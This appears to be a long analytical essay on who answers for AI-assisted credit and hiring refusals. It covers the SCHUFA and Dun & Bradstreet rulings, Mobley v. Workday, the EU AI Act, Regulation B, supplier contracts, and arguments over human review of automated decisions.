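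The Court's main reason was that the narrow reading would leave a gap in protection. The GDPR entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision. Under the narrow reading, only the bank would have made a decision, so OQ could not demand that information from SCHUFA, which had it. She could ask the bank, but it generally would not know how SCHUFA had weighed her data. The applicant in the earlier example had the same problem when the lender and the supplier each referred her to the other.

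The ruling did not ban credit scores. An automated decision of this kind is lawful if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. The Court doubted that the German provision on scoring validly authorised such decisions, but left that question to the Wiesbaden court.

Under the ruling, the agency has not taken the decision if the bank really treats the score as one consideration among several, such as income, existing debts and how long it has known the customer. After the judgment, SCHUFA said that most of its customers regarded the score as important but not usually decisive on its own. The Court of Justice heard no evidence about how OQ's bank had reached its refusal, because in this procedure it interprets the law and relies on the national court for the facts.

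The objection does expose something odd about the test, which is that whether a supplier has taken an automated decision can depend on files it never sees. Suppose the example lender and a competitor both buy the supplier's score. The lender refuses 997 of every 1,000 people who score below 600, while the competitor lends to 400 of every 1,000 such applicants because their incomes are good. The supplier performs the same calculation for both, but it has probably taken automated decisions about the lender's applicants and perhaps not about the competitor's. The Court gave no percentage at which reliance becomes strong.

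Still, the alternatives seem worse. If scoring never counted as a decision, any bank could avoid Article 22 by buying its scores and having an employee sign the refusals. If it always counted, an agency would have to justify scores that hardly mattered to anybody. A supplier can ask its customers how they use the score to find out whether its scoring counts as a decision. The ruling also doesn't release the bank, which refused the loan and has its own duties over the data it used.

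### Mobley v. Workday: the supplier as the employer's agent

Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's hiring software and was rejected every time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he had applied. In February 2023 he sued Workday in a federal court in California. *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) points out that he did not sue any of the employers.

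He had to overcome the wording of the federal laws against hiring discrimination, which apply to employers and employment agencies, because Workday sells software. Judge Rita Lin dismissed his first complaint in January 2024 because, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, it did not support his claim that Workday was an employment agency, an agent or an indirect employer. He filed a more detailed complaint the next month.

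This time he largely succeeded. The statutes define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. Lin held that a supplier can be liable as an agent if employers have delegated to it something they traditionally do themselves, such as rejecting applicants (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss*, July 2024). Mobley had plausibly alleged such a delegation. On his account, the software did more than apply the employers' criteria mechanically, since it recommended some candidates and rejected others. The rejections in the middle of the night suggested that no person had been involved.

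Lin contrasted Workday with two suppliers that would not be agents. If an employer sorts applicants by date of birth in a spreadsheet and removes everyone over forty, the company that sells the spreadsheet has taken no part in choosing whom to hire. Neither has the company whose email service carries the rejections. Lin's reasoning is compatible with the view that software is a tool and cannot be anyone's agent, because the alleged agent in Mobley's case is Workday, a company that can own assets, sign contracts and appear in court.

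At the hearing, Lin had asked Workday's lawyer about a hypothetical supplier that deliberately builds a tool to screen out everyone who attended a historically Black college, and sells it to employers who do not know this. The lawyer accepted that an employer could be liable for intentional discrimination only if it knew. Lin concluded that if the supplier could not be liable either, apparently nobody would be, and that the word "agent" was in the statutes to close this gap. The EU Court of Justice reasoned similarly in SCHUFA. In both cases a company argued that the decision belonged to its customer, and the court saw that accepting this would leave the person affected with no one to pursue.

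Mobley lost some of his claims. Lin held that Workday was not an employment agency, because Mobley had found the jobs himself and Workday had not sought out candidates. Mobley also had not alleged facts suggesting that Workday meant to discriminate, so only his disparate impact claims survived. These claims concern practices that disadvantage a protected group, regardless of intent. At this stage, a judge assumes the alleged facts are true and decides only whether they make a plausible case.

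One objection to the agent theory is that Workday is an independent contractor and so falls outside the statutes. An agent normally works under the principal's control, but an employer can't inspect Workday's model or direct how it scores people. Chang replies that agency law requires only a right of control, even if the principal rarely uses it, and that employers keep this right because they can switch a feature off, audit its results, override it or end the contract. If so, Workday's insistence that its customers control the software helps Mobley. Workday's better argument is that an employer that decides for itself whom to reject has not delegated that function to anybody.

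### From one applicant to fifteen thousand

In May 2025, Lin provisionally let the age claim proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. The federal age discrimination statute allows people in a similar position to choose to join a lawsuit as a collective. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) explains that the only consequence at this first stage is that possible members receive a notice. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) called the test for this stage a low bar. After the parties exchange evidence, the defendant can ask the judge to break up the collective, and she then applies a stricter test.

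Workday argued that the group had no members, because its software did not recommend anyone. Lin pointed to Workday's own description of a feature called Candidate Skills Match, which compares an application with the job posting and rates the match "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Workday also argued that employers used its features in different ways. Lin replied that, however much weight each employer gave the results, the plaintiffs shared the same complaint, that a biased system had made them compete on unequal terms.

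Lin's provisional view goes further than SCHUFA. The EU ruling makes the credit agency responsible only if its customer relies heavily on the score. On Lin's view, an applicant could have a claim against Workday even if the recruiter gave the rating little weight, because a biased rating is a disadvantage in any case. This seems right about the unfairness, but it makes the harm harder to prove, because it is difficult to say what the applicant lost if the recruiter ignored the rating altogether.

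The next rulings were mostly about which claims could proceed. In January 2026, Workday argued that job applicants, unlike employees, cannot bring disparate impact claims under the age statute. Two federal appeals courts elsewhere had agreed with that position, as HR Dive noted. Lin rejected it on 6 March 2026. She also dismissed claims under California's discrimination law, because the plaintiffs had not connected them to California, and a disability claim by a plaintiff with cancer and asthma. She let the plaintiffs rewrite all of these claims. The employment lawyer Bussing, in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, concluded that the order changed little.

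That may understate the argument about applicants. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* records that in July 2026 Lin refused to let Workday take that argument to the appeals court immediately. Workday can presumably raise it again on appeal from a final judgment. If Workday wins there, the age claim would fail even if a supplier can legally be an employer's agent.

On 22 June 2026, Lin accepted the rewritten California claims and the disability claim. She had not given permission to add a race claim by one plaintiff or a theory that Workday was liable as an employer because it used the same procedures to hire its own staff, so she struck out both.

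### Workday's answer

In September 2026 the plaintiffs also asked Lin to certify a class action covering race, sex, age and disability. Workday responded on 10 November with two filings, one opposing the class and the other asking Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined by October. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes both filings.

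Workday called itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". Two companies built the three disputed features and trained them on different data; Workday acquired two of the features when it bought another company in 2024. Each customer decides whether to switch the features on and how to configure them, and recruiters and managers at each employer then decide whom to reject. Workday concluded from this that a court could judge only job by job whether it had acted as an agent. Outside court, it told HR Dive that its customers "maintain full control of their hiring processes".

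Workday also argued that for the great majority of the 15,000, there was no evidence that its AI had scored or ranked them. According to Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent*, a French version of a Reuters report, Workday said that most of its customers had never used Candidate Skills Match. This could be a serious problem for the plaintiffs, because someone whose application only passed through Workday's web forms is in the position of a person rejected by email, and by Lin's reasoning the email provider is not liable.

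A hiring feature could be biased without applicants noticing much difference in their results, which weakens another of Workday's points. Workday points out that the plaintiffs' statements describe the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. If a biased feature halved an older applicant's chance of an interview from 10% to 5%, she would expect about 95 rejections from 100 applications instead of about 90.

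The same arithmetic is bad for the plaintiffs, because it makes a long run of rejections poor evidence of bias. To prove their case, they need to compare how the features treated older and younger applicants. Workday says the data the plaintiffs obtained contain no ages, and that their expert did not analyse age and gave no opinion on causation. The company has tested its products for bias, but a magistrate judge ruled the results privileged.

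No court has found that Workday's software discriminates or that Workday is liable for anything in the case. Lin has not yet ruled on either motion, and the hearing is set for 9 March 2027. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026), the latest report, dates from 25 November and describes the request to break up the collective as pending. If Lin grants it, Workday wants her to dismiss the members' claims in a way that leaves each of them free to sue individually, according to Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026).

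### Two responsible parties for one rejection

Nothing in the rulings supports shifting the claim from the employer to the supplier. When Lin explained why an agent can be liable, she started from the rule that an employer cannot escape liability by delegating its hiring to someone else. Under the statutes, the agent counts as an employer in addition to the company that delegated the hiring.

Workday's own defence also leaves employers responsible. If its customers make all the decisions, as it argues, they alone are responsible for any discrimination in them; otherwise, they share the responsibility with Workday. The employers are absent from this lawsuit because Mobley chose not to sue them. Mills reports that a Connecticut law in force since October 2026 bars employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims.

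In the June 2026 ruling, Lin treated Workday's liability under Californian law as independent of its customers', so an applicant would not have to win against the employer before winning against Workday. Workday had argued that it could be liable as an agent only if the employers were liable too. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that she relied on *Raines v. U.S. Healthworks*, a 2023 decision of the California Supreme Court, under which an agent is directly liable for what it does itself on an employer's behalf.

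There are practical reasons to want both. Some discrimination is visible only at the supplier. An employer that rejects Mobley once has a single unremarkable rejection in its files. The pattern appears when someone compares more than 100 rejections, and Lin observed that they had Workday in common. A supplier can also fix a shared fault once for all its customers, and Workday has more than 11,500.

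Supplier liability would be a poor substitute for the employer's, though. The supplier cannot reopen a vacancy, invite the applicant to an interview or tell her what the manager thought of her. It may also not know that a customer has turned a "fair" rating into an automatic rejection. In the lending example, the supplier could correct a fault that took 30 points off the applicant's score, but only the lender could then give her the loan.

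One risk in sharing responsibility is that each company leaves the checking to the other. The employer assumes that the supplier has tested the tool, and the supplier assumes that the employer watches the results. The best protection is to make each company answerable to the applicant for its own part, so that neither can avoid answering her by blaming the other.

### When the system runs somewhere else

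Some of the plaintiffs in Mobley who relied on California's discrimination law neither lived in California nor applied for jobs there. Workday argued that the law should not apply to them. Its lawyers gave the example of a Texan applying to a Texas employer for work in Texas, according to ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’*.

Lin looked at where Workday had acted. The plaintiffs alleged that Workday designed, trained and ran its tools at its headquarters in California, and that the screening and rejection of their applications started there. If so, Workday took part in the alleged discrimination inside California. Applying California law to conduct in California is not extraterritorial, even if the person harmed lives in another state. At a hearing the week before, Lin had called Workday's position "odd", because it seemed to imply that the company was subject to the laws of all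 50 states and of countries around the world.

As in the agent ruling, Lin assumed that the allegations were true. *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, a podcast by Duane Morris, the law firm where Maatman and his co-authors work, stresses that the court has not ruled on the merits. The ruling concerns only Workday. It doesn't put the Texan employer under Californian law, and that employer must still obey federal and Texas law. The applicant therefore keeps any claims she has under those laws, and may have gained one in California.

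Workday's Texan example is still somewhat persuasive. A Texan applicant might get protections that the Texan legislature chose not to give her, because of where an employer's software supplier has its offices. And if, under the ruling, Californian law applies because Workday runs its tools in California, a supplier could try to avoid that law by running its tools in Nevada.

Legislators can prevent that by basing a law's reach on where a system's output is used. Article 2(1)(c) of the EU's AI Act applies the Act to providers and deployers outside the Union if the output of their AI system is used in the Union. A provider is roughly the company that develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. Most suppliers are providers under this definition.

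A Spanish lender might send its applicants' details to a supplier in Brazil and get back a score for each. Article 2(1)(c) of the Act covers the supplier because the lender uses the scores in Spain, even if the supplier has never sold an AI system in Europe and its model stays on servers in Brazil. The rule is meant to prevent circumvention, according to the Act's preamble, which describes a very similar arrangement. The lender is covered wherever the servers are, because it is a deployer established in the Union.

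The rule's limits are less clear. The preamble refers to output intended for use in the Union, whereas the article requires only that somebody uses it there. The difference matters to a supplier whose customer passes scores to a European subsidiary without the supplier's knowledge. The Act also does not define "used". If a Brazilian bank relies on a score to refuse a loan to a Brazilian who lives in Lisbon, the bank arguably uses the score in Brazil, but the refusal takes effect in Portugal.

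A law that applies to a foreign supplier can also be hard to enforce. A Spanish authority can send inspectors to the lender, but it would need help from Brazil to visit the supplier. EU financial law deals with this problem for the most important technology companies. Once the authorities designate a supplier from outside the Union as critical, a bank may use it only if it sets up a subsidiary in the Union within a year. Few scoring companies are likely to qualify as critical, so in practice the applicant and the supervisor will often depend on the lender. This is a further reason to keep the lender responsible when the system runs abroad.

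Where a system is run or used can therefore add one or more legal regimes. A Californian supplier that scores applicants for a Spanish employer could be subject to Californian law because it runs the tool in California, and to the AI Act because the employer uses the result in Spain. The employer still has all its own duties.

### How a buyer becomes a provider

Under the AI Act, responsibility can also move from the supplier to the deployer. The Act puts its heaviest duties on the providers of high-risk systems, which include most systems for assessing people's creditworthiness or selecting job applicants. A provider must assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements before anyone uses it, document how it works, and design it so that people can oversee it. Deployers have fewer duties. The rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet, but contracts signed now may well still be running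 when they do.

Article 25 makes a deployer the provider of a high-risk system in three situations:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market. The example lender would do this if it presented the supplier's credit model to the public as its own product. The two companies can agree in their contract to divide the provider's obligations differently.
- It makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system, meaning a change that the original provider did not plan for in its assessment and that affects whether the system meets the requirements. Retraining the credit model on the lender's own loans could qualify. Moving the cut-off from 600 to 620 probably would not, if the supplier designed the score for customers to set their own cut-offs.
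- It changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk. An employer might do this by taking a general-purpose chatbot and setting it up to rank job applicants.

The original provider then stops being the provider of that system, but it still has to cooperate with the new provider and give it the information and technical access it needs. This change of roles is stricter on deployers than anything in SCHUFA or Mobley, where the supplier's responsibility is added to the customer's. It is fair where the deployer has made something new, because the original provider cannot assess a use it never planned.

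The chatbot case is probably the one that will catch most organisations unprepared. Retraining a credit model takes specialists and a budget, and somebody is likely to ask a lawyer first, whereas a recruiter can paste 200 applications into a chatbot in an afternoon and ask for the best ten. It is debatable whether doing this once changes the system's purpose in the legal sense, but an employer that made it normal procedure would have trouble denying the change. If the supplier had clearly ruled out turning the chatbot into a high-risk system, the supplier would not have to hand over the documentation, and the employer would have a provider's duties for a model it knows almost nothing about.

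## How can an organisation answer for a system it cannot see into?

Most deployers never become providers, but they face a milder form of the same problem. The lender in the example owes the refused applicant an explanation, while the supplier holds the model, its test results and many of the logs. Piernot's *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* argues that EU law is getting better at settling which organisation has the legal duty, but that the organisation that must explain a decision often lacks the evidence to do so.

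The lender could pay compensation without knowing what went wrong, but it could not give the applicant real reasons or correct her file. She probably cares more about the reasons and the correction, since she wanted a loan.

### Reconstructing one refusal

Suppose the applicant who scored 580 in March complains in October. The lender sends her details to the supplier again, and this time the score is 604, high enough for an offer. The supplier may have replaced the model in June. A debt on her credit record may have dropped off over the summer. Or somebody at the lender may have mistyped her income in March, in which case the refusal was a mistake. To tell which of these happened, the lender needs records from the day of the refusal.

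| Evidence | What it helps to establish | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Details the lender sent | Whether her own data were right | Lender |
| Data the supplier added, such as credit records | Whether someone else's record was wrong | Supplier |
| Model version and settings | Whether an update explains the new score | Supplier |
| Score | Where she stood against the cut-off | Both |
| Factors behind the score | Why she scored 580 | Supplier |
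| Tests of that version | How often it made errors, and for whom | Supplier, unless the lender ran its own |
| Cut-off in force that day | Whether the lender followed its own rule | Lender |
| What the employee saw | Whether she could have noticed a problem | Lender, if its software saved this |
| What the employee did, and how long she took | Whether anyone considered the case | Lender, if its software saved this |

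The lender holds, or could hold, about half of this evidence. If it did not record its own cut-off or what its employee did, it cannot blame the supplier's secrecy for that.

The model version is the easiest item to lose. According to Piernot, companies that connect their software to an AI service often log inputs and outputs, but not the version, settings or thresholds behind a particular result. He gives no figures, but the claim is plausible because developers mostly keep logs to find faults, and a refusal that goes out on time does not look like a fault. Saving the version number when the system produces a result takes almost no effort, but working out months later which version was running may be impossible.

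### Specific reasons for a credit refusal

US law has long required lenders to explain refusals, so they need at least some of this evidence. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender generally has 30 days to notify a refused applicant. It must either give its specific reasons or tell her that she can ask for them, as Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* explains. Under the text of the rule, which a user posted on the forum BankersOnline, a lender cannot just cite its internal policies or tell the applicant that she failed to reach the qualifying score. For example, "You scored 580 and we require 600" would be an unlawful explanation even if it were true.

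The regulator, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), officially interprets the rule to mean that the reasons must be factors the system actually scored. One method it accepts is to compare the applicant with people who only just passed. Suppose those people score 605 on average. Compared with them, the applicant gets 30 points fewer for missed payments and 10 fewer for her card balances, but 15 more for her time in the same job, so she scores 580. The main reasons for her lower score are missed payments and card balances, in that order.

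The lender can do this sum only if the supplier provides the points for each factor. Suppliers of US credit scores commonly return codes for the main factors along with the score, presumably because their customers could not otherwise lawfully use the score to refuse people. A duty on the deployer can therefore change what suppliers sell. The sum is less reliable for a model whose factors interact, because the supplier must then estimate each factor's contribution, and two reasonable methods can produce different reasons for the same refusal.

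The duty to give reasons has survived two recent changes. The CFPB took the position in its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) that a lender cannot excuse missing reasons by pointing to the complexity of its algorithm. It withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*, but the circular only interpreted Regulation B, so the rule itself did not change. The CFPB then amended the regulation with effect from 21 July 2026. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists three changes, none of which concerns the notice of reasons.

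The amended regulation no longer recognises disparate impact claims, the kind that Mobley brought against Workday. Other laws may still allow them, but lenders now have less reason to ask a supplier whether it has tested its model for bias. The applicant still has a right to the reasons for her own refusal, but they will rarely reveal a pattern across thousands of people.

### Dun & Bradstreet Austria and trade secrets

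In a judgment of 27 February 2025 (case C-203/22), the EU Court of Justice considered how much an explanation of an automated decision must contain. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman, called CK in the court papers, a contract costing 10 euros a month, based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. An Austrian court held in 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet owed CK more information about the logic of the assessment. She was still trying to enforce that ruling when a court in Vienna referred the case to the EU court.

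The Court of Justice held that a person in CK's position can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to her data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so a complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. For the example applicant, the company could say that with one missed payment instead of three, she would have scored 612.

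Dun & Bradstreet argued that further details would reveal trade secrets. The Court held that a company making this claim must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides how much the person gets to see. It also held that national law cannot have a general rule excluding access to trade secrets, as Austrian law did.

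This goes further than Regulation B. A US lender has to name the factors but, under the official interpretation, need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. To tell her that one missed payment would have meant a score of 612, someone has to run altered data through the version of the model used to refuse her. Under the SCHUFA ruling, the credit agency must give this explanation when the lender draws strongly on its score. In other cases the lender may have to give it, and can do so properly only if the supplier still has the old version and agrees to run it.

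CK's experience also suggests that this right is slow to use. She spent more than five years enforcing a decision in her favour over a 10-euro phone contract, and few people would do the same.

### What the AI Act will require suppliers to hand over

The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to inform deployers before anything goes wrong. Under Article 13, the provider must supply instructions for use that cover the system's purpose, its accuracy, known risks and, where appropriate, the groups for which it performs worse. Article 12 requires the system to be able to record events automatically, and the instructions must explain how deployers can collect, store and interpret these logs. Providers and deployers must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period.

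Amendments that came into force in July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for systems that assess creditworthiness or select job applicants. Until then, a deployer has to obtain the same information by contract or under other laws.

Even after that date, the duties will leave gaps. The six-month retention period is short enough that an employer that rejected someone in March could lawfully have deleted its logs by the time she complained in October, if no other law made it keep them. Banks have to keep their logs with the records that financial services law requires, which may last longer. In the US, Regulation B makes lenders keep consumer applications and the information they used to evaluate them for 25 months. Deployers also have to keep only the logs "under their control". When the supplier hosts the system, it will probably hold most of the logs, and the Act gives regulators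 a clearer right to see them than it gives the deployer. Yet under Article 86, the person refused asks the deployer to explain the system's role in the decision.

### The discovery order in Mobley v. Workday

In a US lawsuit, each side can normally demand relevant documents and data from the other before trial, a process called discovery. The plaintiffs in Mobley asked for Workday's bias tests and its customers' data on applicants. Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused both requests on 29 May 2026.

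Workday's lawyers had chosen the data for the tests and used the results to give legal advice, and the company restricted access to people who needed the material for that purpose. Beeler held that attorney-client privilege, which keeps a client's dealings with its lawyers confidential, protected the data, code and results. The plaintiffs objected that privilege covers communications and not facts. Houston Harbaugh's *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed*, a newsletter for lawyers who defend employers and their suppliers, explains that she distinguished raw data, which are not privileged, from a lawyer's choices about what to compile and how to analyse it, which can be privileged because they may reveal the lawyer's thinking.

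The plaintiffs also argued that Workday had given up the privilege by advertising its tests in a public "AI Fact Sheet". Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that Beeler found this insufficient, because Workday had mentioned only that the tests existed, and had done so outside the lawsuit. Using favourable results to defend itself in court would be riskier, according to Houston Harbaugh. In November 2026, Boursorama reported Workday's statement that it rigorously tests its products for bias, but employers that rely on this have to take it on trust.

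The dispute over applicant data depended on Workday's contract with its customers. Under the contract, customers own their data, according to CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026). Workday may disclose the data when the law requires, but Favro notes in *AI Governance* that a customer can go to court to stop the disclosure. Beeler concluded that Workday had no legal right to obtain the data on demand, and so did not control it in the sense that the discovery rules require. Meanwhile, some of the companies the plaintiffs had subpoenaed told the plaintiffs to get the data from Workday, and Beeler encouraged everyone to work it out together.

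Beeler did order Workday to give the plaintiffs its reports to two federal agencies that enforce employment discrimination law. Workday uses the same tools to hire its own staff, so the reports could show what it knew about demographic disparities. On 24 June, Judge Lin called Beeler's decision "well-reasoned".

The ruling on the tests gives careful suppliers a legal reason to hide them from the deployers that most need them. Favro advises companies that want the ruling's protection to limit access to lawyers and the technical experts working under them. According to a PYMNTS summary of another law firm's analysis, a company could lose the privilege by disclosing its tests to third parties, which would include customers. Without the protection, though, suppliers might test less, because every bad result could become evidence against them. Houston Harbaugh recommends keeping tests for legal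 advice separate from tests for regulatory compliance. A deployer could ask for the compliance tests, but those will probably show the system in a better light than the tests done for legal advice.

The ruling on applicant data is more useful to deployers, because an employer that owns its data can test the tool without seeing the model's code. Suppose it has 2,000 applications and finds that the tool rated 30% of applicants under 40 as "strong" but only 18% of older ones. That gap would be a good reason to stop using the ratings until someone could explain it, though it would not prove discrimination, since the groups may differ in relevant experience. To run this test, the employer needs to know or estimate the applicants' ages. It also needs to keep the records, because CDF Labor Law warns that a court or agency may treat missing data as a sign of adverse impact.

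### What the contract decides

CDF Labor Law says that the ruling depended almost entirely on the wording of the contract. Contract terms also determine how much a deployer can recover from its supplier. An article on Mondaq, which publishes law firms' commentary, claims that most AI contracts still use terms from ordinary software subscriptions, such as low limits on liability and few rights to information. The article gives no data, so it is better evidence of these lawyers' concerns than of how common such terms are.

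In its main example, a company pays 100,000 dollars a year for a hiring tool, and the contract limits the supplier's liability to the last twelve months of fees. Such a cap affects safety as well as compensation. In the earlier lending example, a faulty version had a 10% chance each year of causing losses of 1,000,000, and the supplier could fix the fault for 20,000. If the lender has to compensate its applicants in full and the cap is 100,000, the lender bears at least 900,000 of the loss. The supplier's expected bill is only

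0.1 × 100,000 = 10,000,

so the fix is not worth its while. With a cap of three years' fees, the expected bill would be 30,000 and the supplier would pay for the fix. Three customers with the same cap and the same fault would have the same effect, so a cap matters less when a supplier has many customers and all of them are likely to claim.

An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses from certain claims. Suppliers often offer one for copyright and patent claims, but it would not cover an applicant's claim of discrimination. The Mondaq article adds that customers sometimes indemnify the supplier, and may then have to pay for faults in a model they cannot change.

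Even a generous indemnity from the supplier would only reimburse the lender. The applicant is not a party to that contract, so it cannot take away her rights against the lender. If the lender must give her reasons within 30 days, it must do so whether or not the supplier has promised to pay for mistakes. The supplier's payment would not reopen her file either, and if the supplier went bankrupt, the lender would still owe her the same things. Likewise, under the GDPR, when several companies are responsible for the same unlawful processing, the injured person can claim the full amount from any of them, and that company can then recover the others' shares.

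An indemnity is still worth having, particularly for a small lender that one large claim could ruin. But to answer the applicant, the lender needs terms that give it evidence:

- The right to audit the supplier and test the model. The lender can then run its old loan files through the model and see its error rates, even if it never sees the code.
- Notice of changes. If the supplier announces a new version a month ahead, the lender can score 1,000 old files on both versions. If 40 of them cross the cut-off, somebody should look at those 40 before the switch.
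- Access to logs. For each score, the supplier should record the model version, the data it added and the main factors, and keep them for as long as an applicant can complain.
- Help with complaints, lawsuits and regulators' questions, within a fixed time. A lender with 30 days to give reasons cannot wait 60 for the supplier.
- A workable exit. The lender should be able to take its records with it when the contract ends, and have the supplier rerun a retired version for complaints that arrive later.

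The last two terms are easy to overlook because they matter only after the relationship has gone wrong, when the supplier has the least reason to help.

### When the buyer is too small to bargain

A large bank might get all of this, but a credit union with 5,000 members will probably get the supplier's standard contract and have no power to inspect the model. If small lenders could use this as a defence, their applicants would have fewer rights than a large bank's, and suppliers would have even less reason to disclose anything to small customers. These are reasons to hold small lenders responsible too, even though it may seem unfair.

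Legislators can do some of the bargaining for small buyers. The AI Act's instructions for use will go to every deployer, whatever its size. The Digital Operational Resilience Act already requires EU financial firms to include rights of inspection and audit, and a transition period on exit, in contracts for technology services that support critical or important functions. A small bank can tell its supplier that the law requires these terms. But mandatory disclosure mostly covers a system's general performance, so it will not explain why one applicant scored 580.

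Small buyers can also share the cost of checking. If the test that costs one lender 60,000 a year served twenty lenders equally well, each would pay 3,000. The US banking agencies' 2023 guidance lets banks collaborate in this way, although each remains responsible for managing its own risks. A shared audit works best for finding faults in the model itself, and could easily miss a problem that arises only from one lender's cut-off or among its customers. Who pays for the audit also matters, since an auditor that the supplier chose might be reluctant to fail its model.

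The remaining option is to decline to use the tool. Regulation B already comes close to requiring this, since a lender that cannot obtain specific reasons for a score cannot lawfully refuse credit because of it. Declining could leave small lenders behind large ones, and if the opaque model is more accurate, some applicants who would have repaid will not get a loan. But the lender could switch to a simpler model, or it could use the supplier's score only to send offers to people with high scores and have an employee who does not see the score decide all other applications from the file. Those applicants would wait longer, but the lender could explain each refusal from its own records.

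## Should a human have the last word?

A lender that has an employee decide from the file can explain each refusal, but it may also refuse more people by mistake than one that lets an AI decide. Whether a person should have the last word depends partly on whether the person or the AI makes fewer mistakes, and partly on whether a human decision is worth something to the applicant even when it is no more accurate.

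People already shape every automated decision when they set up the system, so Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, treats the demand for a human decision as a demand that someone look at the case after the system has produced its output. Huq wrote mainly about American public bodies that decide on bail or welfare, but most of his arguments also apply to lenders and employers.

### Reasons that someone can be held to

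Critics of automated government complain that opaque systems cannot give reasons when they take away someone's rights, according to *The Automated State* (2024), a law review article. A lender can often extract some reasons from a model, as US credit law requires. But a person who gives a reason also commits to applying it to similar cases. If an employee tells an applicant that her income is too irregular, the applicant can reply that the lender accepted her colleague, whose income is just as irregular. The employee then has to find a difference between the two or change her mind. A list of factor codes creates no such commitment, because the next version of the model may weigh income differently and no one has to defend the change.

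Huq replies that human minds are opaque too. A defendant with no legal training may find a criminal court as baffling as an algorithm, and sometimes the clearest explanation of a model comes from a second program. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks people reliably report what moved them, but a weaker answer to the point about commitment, because the lender can hold the employee to her stated reason even if something else influenced her. Still, the person who defends the reason need not have made the decision. It would work just as well if a manager had to justify the refusal a week later and reversed it if she could not.

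### The case the model never measured

Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, argues that only human judgment can serve individual justice, the idea that each case should be assessed on its own merits, without comparing it to earlier cases or generalising from them. Geddes (2022), in *The Death of the Legal Subject*, makes a similar argument about courts. According to her, predictive algorithms draw their authority from patterns across a population, whereas courts have traditionally tried to understand the particular person.

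Suppose the applicant who scored 580 missed three payments because she was in hospital. If the model has no field for this, it treats her like anyone else who missed three payments. An employee who reads a letter from the hospital can see that the missed payments are weak evidence of whether she will pay next year.

The psychologist Paul Meehl, who strongly favoured statistical prediction, gave the standard example of such an exception. A formula predicts that a man will almost certainly go to the cinema tonight, but he has just broken his leg. Anyone who knows about the leg should ignore the formula. However, people tend to see such exceptions where there are none. The hospital letter counts as one only if people with such letters repay more often than others with the same missed payments.

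This also suggests a problem for individual justice in its pure form, because the employee who discounts the hospital stay is herself generalising from what she knows about illness and money. Huq makes much the same objection. He adds that an organisation can give a machine individual evidence, and that a person can rely on statistics. He sees nothing wrong with using general evidence for decisions that are predictions, and governments already use such evidence when they require seat belts.

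He takes more seriously the case where a decision blames someone for the past, and borrows an example from the philosopher Martin Smith. A laptop's screen is blue nine-tenths of the time. Its owner, who is out, can reasonably bet that it is blue now. A friend who walks past and sees blue has a different kind of support for her belief, because she would normally have noticed if the screen were red.

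Similarly, a benefits agency might know that nine in ten claimants with a certain profile hide some of their earnings. If it fines everyone with that profile, it also fines the honest tenth, and nobody in the group gains by being honest. Huq grants that such fines would not deter, but he regards deterrence as the state's interest, not as grounds for an individual's complaint. He seems to dismiss the individual's complaint too quickly, since an honest claimant can object that the agency punished her for something she did not do. But she needs evidence about her own earnings, such as payslips, and software might be able to check those.

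### Respect and the chance to be heard

Another argument is that respecting people includes having a person judge them. Huq quotes the legal scholar Jerry Mashaw, who wrote of a human "need to explain and justify our actions" and thought that losing the opportunity "denies our self-worth". T.R.S. Allan, a British legal scholar, linked participation to citizenship, arguing that the law's moral claim to a citizen's allegiance depends on treating her as a morally responsible equal. On either view, a hearing matters even if it does not change the result.

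Huq doubts that people treat one another so well in practice. In a busy welfare office, a claimant may have to expose her failings to a powerful stranger who decides within minutes and may simply dislike her. A form on a screen could spare her that. He mentions a therapy chatbot that users found easier to talk to because they did not feel judged. He also thinks the wish for a human decision-maker may fade, so that what people now find dehumanising will seem ordinary to their children. If a claimant wants a person to decide because a person might show mercy, Huq answers that mercy is discretionary, so nobody can have a right to it.

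Neither side has much evidence here. Huq describes his own examples as suggestive, and the people who liked the chatbot had chosen to use it. If some claimants prefer a person and others prefer a form, an agency could let them choose. Huq also admits that he has no complete answer to Allan if the state's legitimacy depends on personal participation. Allan's argument has little bearing on a private lender, because a lender does not claim anyone's allegiance.

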